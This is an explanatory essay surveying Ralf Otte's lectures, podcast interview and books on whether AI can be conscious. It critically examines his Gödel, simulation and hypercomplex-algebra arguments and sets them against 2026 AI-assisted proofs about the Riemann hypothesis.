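# Ralf Otte's talks and interviews on the limits of artificial intelligence

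## Who is Ralf Otte, and where has he spoken about AI?

Ralf Otte is a German engineer who teaches automation technology and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Technische Hochschule Ulm, a university of applied sciences in southern Germany. In his lectures, interviews and popular books, he repeatedly asks whether a machine can have a mind.

He came to that question from industry. According to a short biography on the bookseller AbeBooks's site, which comes from Otte's own website, he ran a centre for data mining, the search for useful patterns in large stores of data, at an international corporation from 1992 to 2004. While in that job, he completed a doctorate in 1998 on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on nerve cells that learn from examples and underlie most of today's AI. He headed a Swiss data mining company from 2004 to 2015 and has been a professor since. When Otte calls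 machine learning nothing but clever mathematics, he is talking about tools he worked with for more than two decades.

Otte's interest in consciousness began with an unusual question from his employer. He tells the story in a podcast interview whose transcript Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published in *In der heutigen KI ist kein Geist* ("There is no mind in today's AI"). In 2006 or 2007, the owner of the Bühler Group, the Swiss firm where Otte then worked, asked him whether thoughts alone could influence material processes. A laboratory at Princeton had tested this with random number generators, and Otte's team rebuilt the experiments. Several hundred people watched a screen and tried, for money, to make a generator put out more ones or more zeros. Otte says the result was not statistically significant, but that some individuals managed it. With several hundred people trying, a few will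 succeed by luck, and the overall null result gives no reason to think their thoughts had any effect. Otte calls the story anecdotal, but he kept wondering how something immaterial could act on matter at all.

His attempt at a solution appeared in 2016 as *Vorschlag einer Systemtheorie des Geistes* ("Proposal for a systems theory of the mind"), a technical book that he still cited in 2023 as the mathematical basis of his work. He then wrote popular books, starting with *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* (2019), which has 458 pages and requires only upper-school mathematics. The second edition (2023) has 512 pages. In 2021 he published a shorter book for lay people, *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz. Risiko und Chance für Dummies* (2021). Campus published his *Maschinenbewusstsein* (2021) ("Machine consciousness") the same year. He wrote it for everyone who wants to understand what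 may be coming, especially decision-makers and politicians.

Otte tells all these audiences that software AI, his term for AI that runs as a program on a digital computer, simulates thinking, learning and some creativity so well that people mistake the simulation for the real thing. He says it understands and perceives nothing, and that no further work on the software will change that. He adds that certain other machines, with a physical structure closer to the brain's, could perhaps acquire a rudimentary consciousness, but never more than its lowest level, perception.

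Otte (2023), in *Kann KI ein Bewusstsein haben?* ("Can AI have a consciousness?"), the slides of a lecture in Jena, expressed the same idea in terms of weak and strong AI. Strong AI would have consciousness, feelings and a will, and he said none existed in 2023. He classed all existing AI as weak. He ranked intelligence in three ascending stages, logical deduction, learning and creativity, and placed weak AI at the creativity stage.

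Otte distinguishes weak from strong AI by whether a system has any inner life, not by how well it performs. A program could beat every human at every task and still be weak AI, so no benchmark result can refute the distinction. But Otte also says that weak AI will fail at particular jobs, including fully autonomous driving, and events can prove those predictions wrong.

### The podcast, the lectures and the rest

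The fullest record of Otte in conversation is episode 3 of *Selbstbewusste KI* ("Self-aware AI"), a podcast from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). It came out on 29 September 2020 and lasts 57 minutes and 45 seconds. The host, Karsten Wendland, a professor at KIT's institute for technology assessment, started the series as part of a research project whose title translates roughly as "Clarifying the suspicion of consciousness arising in artificial intelligence". In *Neuer Forschungspodcast „Selbstbewusste KI“* (2020), the press notice for the series, Wendland said that he wanted to bring the topic out of its corner of secrets so that citizens would know what they were dealing with.

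Wendland's project set out to map which groups work on conscious AI and what scientific, commercial or ideological motives drive them. The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs opened the series with an episode called "No consciousness without life". Junichi Takeno was the guest in the twelfth, "Robots will soon possess consciousness". Guests in between included the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the science fiction writer Andreas Eschbach. KIT was collecting positions from guests who openly contradict each other, so its invitation to Otte can hardly have been an endorsement of his views.

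Over coffee and croissants, Wendland asked friendly questions that tested the weak points in Otte's position. He asked where one would have to look for the mind, if cutting open a brain reveals no thoughts. He also asked about panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has mental properties. Otte agreed with it, but insisted that a grain of sand with some trace of mind is still a long way from consciousness. Wendland also asked how dangerous conscious machines would be and how long they would take to build.

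Hyeongjoo Kim, a professor at Chung-Ang University in Seoul who had written his doctorate on Kant's theory of self-consciousness, asked three further questions in recordings. He first asked what Otte means by "mind". Kim said that a machine can of course have a mind if the word means only the ability to calculate, but that a memory chip is not enough if it includes forming a picture of oneself. Otte replied that he had no exhaustive answer, but that for him the mind is more than calculating, thinking and learning, and that it really exists and is different from matter.

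Kim's second question was why anyone who says AI cannot have human-like consciousness would want to build conscious AI. Otte answered that he considers self-consciousness out of reach at present but thinks perception is much simpler. He wants machines to have perception for practical reasons, so that cars and robots can see their surroundings instead of merely processing data about them. The third question was about neuromorphic computers, whose hardware is built like a network of nerve cells, and their connection with quantum theory.

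On 13 December 2023, Otte gave a lecture at the University of Jena, as a guest of the Collegium Europaeum Jenense, on whether AI can have a consciousness. A discussion followed. He began by explaining what the words "artificial" and "intelligent" mean, so he evidently did not assume that everyone in the audience was a specialist. Later slides were more technical and presented plans for neural networks on quantum computers and for an experiment to look for correlations between two such machines 6,000 kilometres apart.

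Otte addressed a different audience in *Beyond algorithm based AI concepts*, a keynote filmed by the University of Luxembourg. The film belongs to a series called *The Ends of the Humanities*, which also includes talks on law, cinema, art and schooling, so his listeners were presumably mostly humanities scholars. The university summarises the keynote as an engineer's case for generating consciousness in machines, which also highlights how far human consciousness depends on having a body. It gives no date for the film.

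The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute abroad, also describes Otte in an English author biography as someone with 30 years in the field who now develops AI processes on quantum computers. The biography does not document any particular talk or interview. His most recent statement for a professional readership is a February 2025 opinion piece in Physik Journal (2025). In it, he responded to the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and referred readers to another of his books, *KI-Illusion und Wirklichkeit* ("AI illusion and reality"), from 2024. The editors add that such pieces do not always reflect the opinion of the German Physical Society.

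He has certainly spoken more often than this. Wendland introduced him as a speaker in demand on several continents, Otte mentioned a recent discussion in Tromsø, and Kim's second question was based on an earlier interview. Otte also told Wendland about a study he had written for a large carmaker, in which he told the company that its cars drive "completely blind". There may well be YouTube interviews from 2025 and 2026 too, but without a confirmed title or channel, or a dated view count, they are little evidence of his audience.

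### How he explains himself to lay people

Otte usually takes something everyone knows and asks what the machine's version of it lacks. In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, he points out that anyone who hears "I love you" from a partner wants it to be true, and adds that those who are content with the simulation are free to marry a robot. In the chapter *Einführung in die Thematik* of a later edition of the first *für Dummies* book, he recalls how the former German chancellor used to shake hands with robots at trade fairs, and wonders whether she knew who or what was facing her. One of his Jena slides contained little more than the words "Hello. I am a green slide!" under a heading about measuring brain states. Everyone in the room experiences green, but the electrical activity in their brains has no colour, so the audience understands the problem of consciousness before hearing any theory.

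Otte's best analogy in the podcast comes from his own profession. Nobody can see or smell an electric field, but physicists detected it by placing a charged test body in it and measuring the force. Otte asks why the mind should not be detectable in the same way. The comparison quickly makes a strange idea seem respectable. It also makes the idea look slightly stronger than it is, because anyone could repeat the physicists' measurement, and Otte has yet to name a test body for the mind that works as reliably.

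In the podcast, Otte admits that one of his simplifications is incorrect. Early on he explains that people see objects where they are because they project the image from the back of the brain onto the object, whereas a computer's data stay in its memory. He concludes that computers cannot "look out". Wendland presses him on how a neuromorphic machine would do so. The answer is that nothing is projected, because in Otte's theory the processes behind seeing have no location and the difference between inside and outside does not apply to them. Wendland calls this a conceptual trap. About 43 minutes in, according to the transcript by Wendland and colleagues, Otte concedes that he still tells conferences that we look out of our heads, although to be correct he would have to say that we do not.

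This can be defended as the sort of white lie every teacher tells, and Otte says he does warn his listeners that no rays leave the skull. But the picture of looking out also makes his case against self-driving cars so easy to grasp, and listeners who remember that picture are left with an idea he himself considers wrong. If they dismiss it as absurd, they are rejecting a claim he does not hold, and being convinced by it is hardly better.

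Wendland mentioned Alan Turing's reputation for slipping jokes into his arguments and asked Otte how much of this was the joker speaking. Otte said a lot of it was, though that didn't make it untrue. He was asking people to change their whole view of the world and give up the belief that only material processes can handle information. Most people refuse, he said, and one has to take that with humour. This answer is disarming, and it also lets him treat disagreement as attachment to an old world view when it might be an objection that needs an answer. To his credit, he immediately added that he was in no position to claim he was right. He wanted to build a machine a thousand times better than today's, and he thought the philosophers would listen only then.

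Otte's vocabulary also changes with his audience. In *Maschinenbewusstsein* he prefers "consciousness" to "mind" because, he argues, every reader knows they have consciousness. In Jena he proposed dropping the word for machines and speaking of "hypercomplex data spaces", to avoid confusion with psychology or religion. His confidence varies too. In 2021 he told general readers that elementary forms of consciousness in neuromorphic machines were "almost" unavoidable, while in 2023 he told the Jena audience that it might be possible to equip certain machines with them. He may have grown more careful in those two years, but anyone who quotes him should check when he was speaking and to whom.

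### How far his words carry

Otte's audience extends beyond universities. Germany's federal ministry of education and research funded the project behind the podcast. KIT announced his episode by name in a press notice and put the series on Spotify and Apple Podcasts, where anyone could hear it for free. The transcript's licence lets others reprint it. His publishers, Wiley-VCH and Campus, sell to ordinary bookshops, and one of his books has had a second, longer edition, which suggests that the first sold.

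There are no audience figures for any of this. KIT published its notice the day before the episode, so the notice couldn't include listener numbers, and the number of editions doesn't show how many copies were sold. Even less is known about how listeners and readers responded. Otte wrote *Maschinenbewusstsein* partly for politicians, but that doesn't show that any of them read it or voted differently afterwards. Showing influence would require evidence such as a parliamentary paper that cites him or a carmaker that changed its plans after his study.

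## Why does he say that software only simulates thinking?

In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte accepts that software AI can think and learn, provided those words mean mathematical procedures, because a computer only runs algorithms (finite lists of exact instructions). In *Einführung in die Thematik*, he says that a giant gearbox with enough cogwheels could add numbers or work through a chain of logic, and that a computer is a handier machine for the same jobs. But he argues that human thinking includes more than a gearbox can do.

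Otte's three levels of intelligence are logical, inductive and cognitive. Logical intelligence draws conclusions from given premises, which he equates with thinking, and inductive intelligence finds rules in examples, which he equates with learning. Cognitive intelligence combines the two and stands for creativity. His Jena slides place the software of 2023 at this top level, but they also list creativity and invention among the things AI does worse than people. In the published keynote, he goes further and says that algorithmic computers cannot create anything. He can reconcile these claims only by saying that the machine simulates creativity, so his position depends heavily on what "simulate" means.

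The Jena slides also list six limits that Otte calls insurmountable for software AI:

1. Understanding: it does not understand what it is doing.
2. Inference: it cannot deduce all the truths in the world.
3. Learning: it cannot learn universally valid knowledge.
4. Seeing: it perceives nothing, because perception requires consciousness.
5. Feeling: it has no feelings.
6. Willing: it has no will.

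He adds two hurdles that he considers merely practical: the huge amounts of data that learning systems need, and their errors on unfamiliar cases.

Anyone can test the limits on inference and learning by looking at what machines produce. But no output could show whether a machine has feelings or a will in Otte's sense, because he means an inner life. People use "understanding" and "seeing" to mean either a skill or an experience. A good translation shows skill with meaning, whether or not the translator experiences anything. Otte often concludes that machines lack the skill because they lack the experience, but that inference needs a separate argument.

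### What Gödel's theorem rules out

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that if such a theory never contradicts itself, has axioms that a machine could list, and contains enough arithmetic, then some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved in it.

Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs. He then built a sentence that says, in effect, "this sentence has no proof in the theory". Checking a proof is arithmetic, so if the theory proved this sentence, it would also prove that the sentence has a proof, and would contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true, because it says that it has no proof.

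Otte admires this as one of the greatest feats of genius ever. In the interview that Wendland and colleagues transcribed, he argued that computers can run only logics, that logics miss infinitely many truths, and that people can handle truths that nobody can prove. If so, people can reach truths that machines cannot. In Physik Journal he argued more generally that the limits of mathematics are the ultimate limits of any AI, but that biological intelligence does not have to obey mathematical laws.

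The philosopher John Lucas argued along these lines in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, whom Otte names as an influence, revived the argument in 1989. They said that for any machine, a person can see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the machine cannot prove it. Hilary Putnam had published the standard reply in 1960, to an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the machine's theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person also has to know that the theory is consistent.

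People have no reliable way of knowing whether a complicated theory is free of contradictions. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he trusted, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A theory that captured everything a mathematician can work out would be far harder to check than Frege's. Gödel was more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can solve, and he left open that both might be true.

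Otte also told Wendland that everything on a machine is provable, since otherwise nobody could implement it. This is wrong. Any competent programmer could write a program that works through every possible proof in standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and stops if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the program will run for ever, but set theory cannot prove that it will. Otte seems to mean that engineers could in principle trace each step a program took to reach its answer. They could, but that doesn't prove the answer correct. A language model can state a falsehood, or a lucky guess that nobody can prove, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this any more than it prevents a person from guessing.

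In the keynote he adds the puzzle of the Cretan who says that all Cretans lie. According to Otte, a computer would never finish working out whether the man is lying, whereas a person could step outside the logic and say that he is, having met him in Athens. This version is simple to solve, because the statement is false as long as some Cretan sometimes tells the truth. Even with a true paradox such as "this sentence is false", a programmer can make the computer stop after a million steps and do something else. Otte suggests that people cope because the self somehow contains itself completely, but he calls this only a thesis.

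He even used Gödel's theorem to argue that only people should make decisions about people, such as who goes to prison or gets an operation. The theorem is about arithmetic and doesn't support such a rule, though there are other good reasons for it.

### More problems than programs

Another argument in the keynote relies on counting. Algorithms are countable, meaning they could all go in an endless numbered list, but problems are uncountable because no such list could hold them all. Otte concludes that AI cannot solve most problems, even in principle.

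The mathematics is correct. Every program is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, so programs can be numbered by sorting them by length, and alphabetically within each length. Each set of whole numbers gives a problem, which is to decide whether a given number belongs to the set. If someone had a complete list of these sets, we could build a new set that contains 1 exactly if the first set does not, contains 2 exactly if the second set does not, and so on. The new set would differ from every set on the list in at least one number, so the list could not be complete.

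But almost all of these sets have no finite description, so nobody could ask what belongs to them, because the question would be infinitely long. Any problem a person can state fits into a finite text, and finite texts can be put in a numbered list, just as programs can. So can all the solutions people could write down. Counting therefore doesn't show that people have an advantage over machines.

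Otte could have used a stronger example. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The problem can be stated in one sentence, and no computer can solve all cases of it, but nobody has shown that people can either. For example, nobody knew until November 2026 whether a program searching for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, would ever stop. A proof found with AI then showed that it won't.

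In the Jena slides, Otte makes a looser version of the argument, that infinitely many problems cannot be turned into mathematics. His examples of things AI does badly include small talk and conversations about films. Language models learned small talk from examples, even though nobody has written down equations for it, so the lack of a formula for a task is weak evidence that software can't do it.

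### Swans, apples and new ideas

Otte's argument about learning starts with an ornithologist whose table contains only white swans. A system that learns from this table has to conclude that all swans are white, and Otte says any human knows that this is false. But people know it only because somebody saw a black swan. Europeans assumed all swans were white until Dutch sailors found black ones in western Australia in 1697. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of observed cases guarantees the next one, and that holds for anyone who learns from experience. A language model trained on texts that mention black swans will not conclude that all swans are white either.

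His argument is stronger when he discusses what he calls the extrapolation space, the range of cases far from a system's training data. In *Maschinenbewusstsein* he mentions a 1989 proof that neural networks can learn whatever is learnable. More exactly, mathematicians showed that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired within a bounded region. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and it doesn't apply outside the region.

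A common type of neural network, trained to square numbers between −1 and 1, does this well by joining many short straight lines into an approximate curve. Beyond the last joint it continues in a straight line, so for an input of 10 it outputs something like 19 instead of 100.

Otte's wording varies on how often such errors occur. He writes on one Jena slide that learning systems are "very often" wrong in the extrapolation space, and on the closing slide that they are mostly wrong. In the keynote, he says they produce only wrong results beyond a certain distance. This last claim is too strong, since a system that happens to have found the true rule will be right at any distance.

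Otte contrasts the machine with a person who watches apples fall and arrives at the law of gravitation. He presents this as a creative act that produces completely new and valid knowledge. Newton's law is an awkward example, though, because it also fails when applied far enough from the cases it came from. It gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and Einstein replaced it in 1915 with a theory that gets the orbit right.

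Otte then argues that software can't be creative, because computers only run algorithms and he defines a creative act as one for which no algorithm leads from the starting point to the new idea. This makes his conclusion true by definition. If a computer found a cure for cancer, the discovery would not count as creative, because an algorithm had led to it. The definition may exclude people as well, since nobody has ruled out that an algorithm describes what happened in Newton's head. Otte's phrase about completely new and valid knowledge gives a fairer test, because one can check whether machines produce any.

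In August 2026, Anthropic published a paper on the Riemann zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. According to a note in the paper (Claude, 2026), the argument is the AI model's own, while a human, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation. Anthropic described the result as an unintended by-product of a request to settle the hypothesis. In *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Scientific American judged that AI had made its first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers but had brought the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

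Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which people write mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

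In the announcement quoted in Borretti's *Re: Riemann* (2026), Alpöge says he chose the approach, which was to combine two quite different ideas that both appeared in a simplified setting, and found the right place to apply them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses the months of expert guidance and doubts that current AI could have done the work alone. This is a fair objection to the view that the machine needed no help, but it doesn't support Otte's claim that software can do nothing creative, because by Alpöge's account much of the new mathematics came from the software.

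Other results from 2026 needed much less guidance. Alpöge worked for months, while most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

The two results on the zeta function are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. They don't show that software is as creative in fields where nobody can check ideas as rigorously. But Otte's argument implies that software can't be creative in any field, so one example in mathematics is enough to refute it.

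Still, a correct proof doesn't show that the machine understood it. Torres also repeats Quanta's prediction that mathematicians would probably accept Alpöge's proof before anyone understood it. Otte might well say that Claude didn't understand it either.

### Simulated rain

Otte's most important argument is that simulating a process does not produce the process itself. Computing the equations for a chemical reaction creates no chemicals, a simulated organism is not alive, and a simulated big bang changes only the temperature around the processor. He therefore sees no reason to expect simulated consciousness to be conscious.

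The American philosopher John Searle made this comparison famous in a 1980 paper, where he pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. In the same paper he described the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by looking up the symbols in a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and that a mind needs the brain's "causal powers". Otte uses almost the same phrase when he says that simulations have no "causal power".

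Otte also has his own version of the Chinese room. A computer processes a series of texts, one of which says that whoever receives it will be destroyed after reading it. The computer handles this text like all the others. Otte claims that someone who monitored every current in the machine could not tell that this text had a different meaning. This is doubtful for today's language models, because texts with different meanings produce different internal activity even when they are equally long, and researchers can partly read from that activity what a text is about. Otte's example of rain is better. A program can store the fact that rain is wet and steer a robot under a roof, but it feels nothing when the robot gets wet.

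Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who appeared in the same podcast series, holds a similar view. The title of his episode calls consciousness a causal force and not a clever programming hack. Koch supports integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system act on one another. On this theory, a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain, but a machine with different wiring might have some. That is close to Otte's conclusion, yet Otte rejected the theory as completely wrong when Wendland raised it. Wendland had summarised it as the claim that consciousness suddenly appears once a self-driving car integrates enough information, which makes conscious software sound more plausible under the theory than it is.

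Fuchs, another guest of the series, worries in *Menschliche und künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) that confusing simulation with reality leads people to see their machines as humanlike and themselves as machinelike.

The best reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and by the thoughts and actions it causes. Although simulated rain isn't wet, a simulated calculation is a real calculation. If a program simulates a pocket calculator adding 3 and 4, the 7 it produces is a real answer. Similarly, someone really wins a simulated game of chess. Functionalists say the same of thinking and consciousness, so simulating either would produce the real thing.

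Otte comes close to conceding that software does some real thinking. In the keynote he asks whether a computer that adds two numbers calculates or only simulates calculating, and remarks that the question never mattered to engineers. He then counts rational thinking and learning among the mathematical processes, and grants that mathematics can "generate" at least a large part of them. If so, software does some real thinking, and he exaggerated when he said in Jena that "everything is a simulation". His claim is then that people do other kinds of thinking as well.

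Otte maintains that consciousness is at least a physical property, like weight, and that no equation has ever made anything heavier. He reasons that every object in nature has physical properties, so if consciousness exists in nature, it must be one of them. This doesn't follow, because adding 3 and 4 is also something that physical objects do, and software can do it. The dispute is over whether consciousness resembles weight or addition, and functionalists have not proved their side either.

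Otte also points to a physical difference between brains and computers. In Physik Journal he writes that learning changes the structure of a brain, while in a computer it changes only the contents of registers, the small stores that hold numbers. The difference is real, but register contents are physical too, because they are electrical states in circuits. The comparison alone can't show that consciousness depends on the kind of change that brains undergo, as his argument requires.

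Even if Otte is right about all this, the simulation argument concerns only what a machine experiences, not what it can do. To show that a lack of experience also limits a machine's abilities, he needs the further premise, stated in the keynote, that a system needs consciousness for many interactions with its surroundings. He applies this premise above all to seeing, and so to driverless cars. Unlike the claim about inner experience, it can be tested in practice, because an unconscious machine that did one of these tasks as well as a person would refute the premise for that task.

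## Why does he think that other machines could be conscious?

In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte suggests that consciousness may have nothing to do with intelligence, although many researchers expect it to come with high intelligence because people have a lot of both. In the keynote he draws the two as separate axes of a chart, with today's AI moving further along the intelligence axis and never leaving it. If he is right, cleverer software will not be conscious, while a rather stupid machine might have some consciousness if its hardware is suitable. Which hardware is suitable depends on what consciousness is, and Otte has an unusual theory about that.

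### From a green slide to imaginary energy

Otte infers from the puzzle of his green slide that the green people experience must exist somewhere, because storing information always takes something physical. Instruments don't detect this green in the brain. An EEG records voltages on the scalp and functional MRI tracks blood flow, so both show only neural correlates, the brain activity that accompanies an experience.

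On the Jena slides, Otte argues that even if conscious images are only imaginary, they must be stored somewhere. He also rejects the reply that the images are simply neural activity. That activity is electrical, not green, he says, so the green in an image would again be imaginary and would still have to be stored somewhere. He concludes that conscious processes have no energy that could act on an instrument.

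He dismisses the second reply too quickly. A phone stores a photo of a lawn as electric charge, and no part of the memory chip is green, yet nobody looks for the photo outside the chip. The philosopher Ullin Place named this mistake the phenomenological fallacy in 1956. Otte could object that a phone doesn't experience its photos, and it is a mystery why brain activity feels like anything. But a store that uses imaginary energy doesn't solve that mystery, because such energy isn't green either.

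In the keynote, Otte mentions other possible reasons why nobody has measured consciousness, such as badly designed experiments or a wrong concept of what to look for. The only one he rules out is that consciousness doesn't exist.

Otte next draws on quantum theory, in which physicists describe a particle by a wave function and calculate its energy by applying a mathematical operation to that function. For ordinary matter, the result is a real number. In the interview that Wendland and colleagues transcribed, Otte reasons that instruments would have detected a mind with real-valued energy, so the mind's energy may be another kind of number. The best-known alternatives are the imaginary numbers, which are real multiples of a unit i whose square is −1.

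He cites tachyons, hypothetical particles with imaginary mass, as a precedent. They are a weak one, because Gerald Feinberg gave them an imaginary mass in 1967 so that their energy would be real. Physicists do use energies with an imaginary part to describe unstable nuclei, but that part gives the rate of decay, which can be measured with a Geiger counter.

### Mind, consciousness and grains of sand

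Otte defines matter as every process with real-valued energy, and mind as every wave process with imaginary energy. He holds that consciousness relates to mind as a living body relates to matter. An electron is matter but not a body, and in the same way a grain of sand may contain mind without being conscious. He can therefore sympathise with panpsychism and still call today's robots dead.

He says that mind processes must "condense" in a very complex system before they amount to consciousness. He doesn't know at what point this happens, and compares the question with the unclear boundary between chemistry and life. He guesses that consciousness might begin with the living cell, although he also expects some lifeless machines to have it.

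Philosophers call this difficulty the combination problem. If tiny things have tiny minds, how do those minds combine into one big mind? "Condensing" names the process but doesn't explain it, and Otte admits that he has no equations for consciousness.

His harsh verdict on integrated information theory is odd for the same reason. Moments after rejecting it, he told Wendland that a brain is conscious because its structure *integrates* the elementary mental processes, while a computer leaves them isolated in its memory cells. He and the theory's supporters disagree about what a system has to integrate, but the supporters have a formula for the amount of integration, which researchers can apply to very small systems. He has no similar formula for condensation.

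### The algebra

Consciousness stores information, and engineers often store information by modulating waves, as in radio. Otte therefore wants numbers that can describe mental waves. The numbers must allow oscillations, a Schrödinger equation (the equation for how quantum states change) and Fourier transforms, which split a signal into simple waves. All this must work in a part of the number system that contains no real numbers except 0, because he wants that part to describe what nobody can measure.

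Numbers with more than one imaginary unit are called hypercomplex. The most famous are the quaternions, which William Rowan Hamilton found in 1843, but they fail Otte's test. The separate part needs its own substitute for 1, a number k with k·k = k. Quaternions allow division by any number except 0, so we can divide both sides by k and get k = 1, which is a real number.

*Hypercomplex Algebras and their application to the mathematical formulation of Quantum Theory* (Hertig, Höhmann and Otte, 2014) showed that a different system meets the requirements. *On a heuristic approach to the description of consciousness* (Otte, 2024) uses the same system, with the units i, j and k. Its rules all follow from i·i = −1 and k·k = k if j is another name for i·k. The order of multiplication doesn't matter.

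| Product | Rule | Check with j = i·k |
|---|---|---|
| i·i | −1 | given |
| k·k | k | given |
| i·k | j | definition of j |
| i·j | −k | i·i·k = −k |
| j·j | −k | i·i·k·k = −k |
| k·j | j | i·k·k = i·k = j |

So every number in the system has the form z + k·w, where z and w are ordinary complex numbers, such as 5 + 2i. These are the bicomplex numbers, which Corrado Segre described in 1892, as Hertig and colleagues acknowledge. They are equivalent to pairs of complex numbers, because we can write z + k·w as (z, z + w) and then add and multiply entry by entry.

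Otte writes that probably only one of all the possible multiplication tables has the properties he needs, and that finding it was a kind of discovery. By the formula in the 2014 paper, there are at most 9⁹ tables of this type, or about 387 million. He insists in the keynote that i·j must be −k. But if we swap the names of j and −j, i·j becomes +k, and the waves work just as well. Apart from such changes of name, there may be only one suitable system, but it is Segre's.

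The claim about imaginary energy depends on k. A mental wave in this algebra has the form k·e^(j(px−Et)), where x is position, t is time, p is momentum and E is energy. The usual energy operation returns the same wave multiplied by E, an ordinary real number. Multiplying this wave by k changes nothing, because k·k = k, so the energy can equally well be written as k·E. Hertig and colleagues noticed this and called the value ambiguous.

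They obtained a definite k·E for the expectation value, which in ordinary quantum theory is the average result of many measurements. But k appears in their calculation where an ordinary wave would have a 1. In this part of the algebra k acts as 1, so an energy of k·E is just E in different notation. The mathematics doesn't require calling it imaginary, let alone unmeasurable.

The 2014 paper warns against equating "imaginary" with "not measurable", because nobody can measure the real part of an ordinary wave function either. It left the physical interpretation to later work. Two years later, Otte (2016) wrote in the preface to his book that hypercomplex waves match the special physical properties of mental phenomena. The match is unsurprising, since he and his co-authors had chosen the algebra to describe systems that nobody can measure directly.

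Hypercomplex numbers have an established use in physics. Paul Dirac's 1928 equation for the electron needs coefficients of this kind, and electrons are measurable. Physicists can also test whether quantum theory needs them elsewhere. FAU's *Quantum mechanics* (2025), an article from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, describes a test that Asher Peres proposed in the 1970s. The test compares the patterns that waves form after passing through two or three slits. In standard quantum theory, certain combinations of these patterns cancel out, and a remainder could be a sign of hypercomplex numbers. A neutron experiment in 1984 found no sign of quaternions, which are one kind of hypercomplex number. This doesn't refute Otte, whose numbers multiply differently, but neither the 2014 paper nor the 2024 one proposes a comparable test for them.

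### Could such waves move anything?

Otte knows that waves without any influence on matter would be useless to him. He says they would form a sort of ghost world that nobody could study. To connect them with matter, he multiplies an ordinary wave by a mental one:

e^(ix) · k·e^(jy) = k·e^(j(x+y))

According to Otte, this shows a simple interaction, in which changes in the mental functions can change the ordinary ones, and vice versa. But the equation is an identity, like 2 × 3 = 6. It is true for all values of x and y, and it doesn't describe one thing changing another. To show an interaction, he would need an equation of motion in which the behaviour of the ordinary wave depends on the mental one.

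His algebra makes such an equation hard to write. The product of any two bicomplex numbers is

(z + k·w)(z′ + k·w′) = z·z′ + k·(z·w′ + w·z′ + w·w′)

The part without k is z·z′, which contains neither w nor w′. However often we multiply, the mental parts never affect the ordinary part, though the ordinary parts do affect the mental one. A Schrödinger equation built by multiplying and differentiating such numbers would therefore let matter influence mind but not the reverse. Otte set out to avoid this powerless mind. He could add a rule that lets mind influence matter, but that rule would then explain the influence, and he would have to justify it separately.

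His physical proposal doesn't depend on this formula. He suggests that mind shifts the probabilities of quantum events and never acts on matter directly. He argues that this breaks no physical law, because nobody can find a cause for a single quantum event, such as an atom decaying at one moment and not another.

But physicists can predict very accurately what fraction of a large number of atoms will decay in an hour. If minds shift the probabilities, the counts should differ measurably when a mind is at work. If the counts and every pattern in them stay exactly as quantum theory predicts, the mind has had no effect. Otte replies that although nobody can measure the states directly, some of their effects are very easy to measure. This is a fair answer and makes his theory testable, but it also commits him to finding such an effect, and he concedes that nobody yet knows whether these interactions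 exist in nature or are only mathematical curiosities.

Otte repeated the Princeton tests of whether people can mentally influence random number generators and found no significant effect. The Princeton laboratory and two German groups, in Freiburg and Giessen, had already published a more formal joint repetition in 2000, in which 227 participants tried to push the generators' output up or down. The overall shift was about a tenth of what Princeton had reported earlier, and it wasn't significant either.

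Otte told Wendland that thoughts obviously can influence matter, since he can raise his arm whenever he wants. Everyone agrees that intentions move arms, but if an intention is itself brain activity, raising an arm is one physical process causing another, which doesn't support the idea of immaterial waves.

### How he explains seeing

Otte wants to use consciousness mainly for seeing. When light from a lamp reaches the retina, nerves carry signals to the visual cortex at the back of the head, where a scanner can detect the resulting activity. Yet the person sees the lamp across the room. In the keynote, Otte argues that nerve signals can't explain this. He adds a further stage, an image in consciousness, which is the same thing as the lamp for the person seeing it.

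In the podcast he calls this relation "coincidence". He avoids "entanglement", the term for a quantum link between particles, because physicists tell him they have to prepare such links specially, whereas he thinks that mental waves, which have no location, connect with outside objects automatically.

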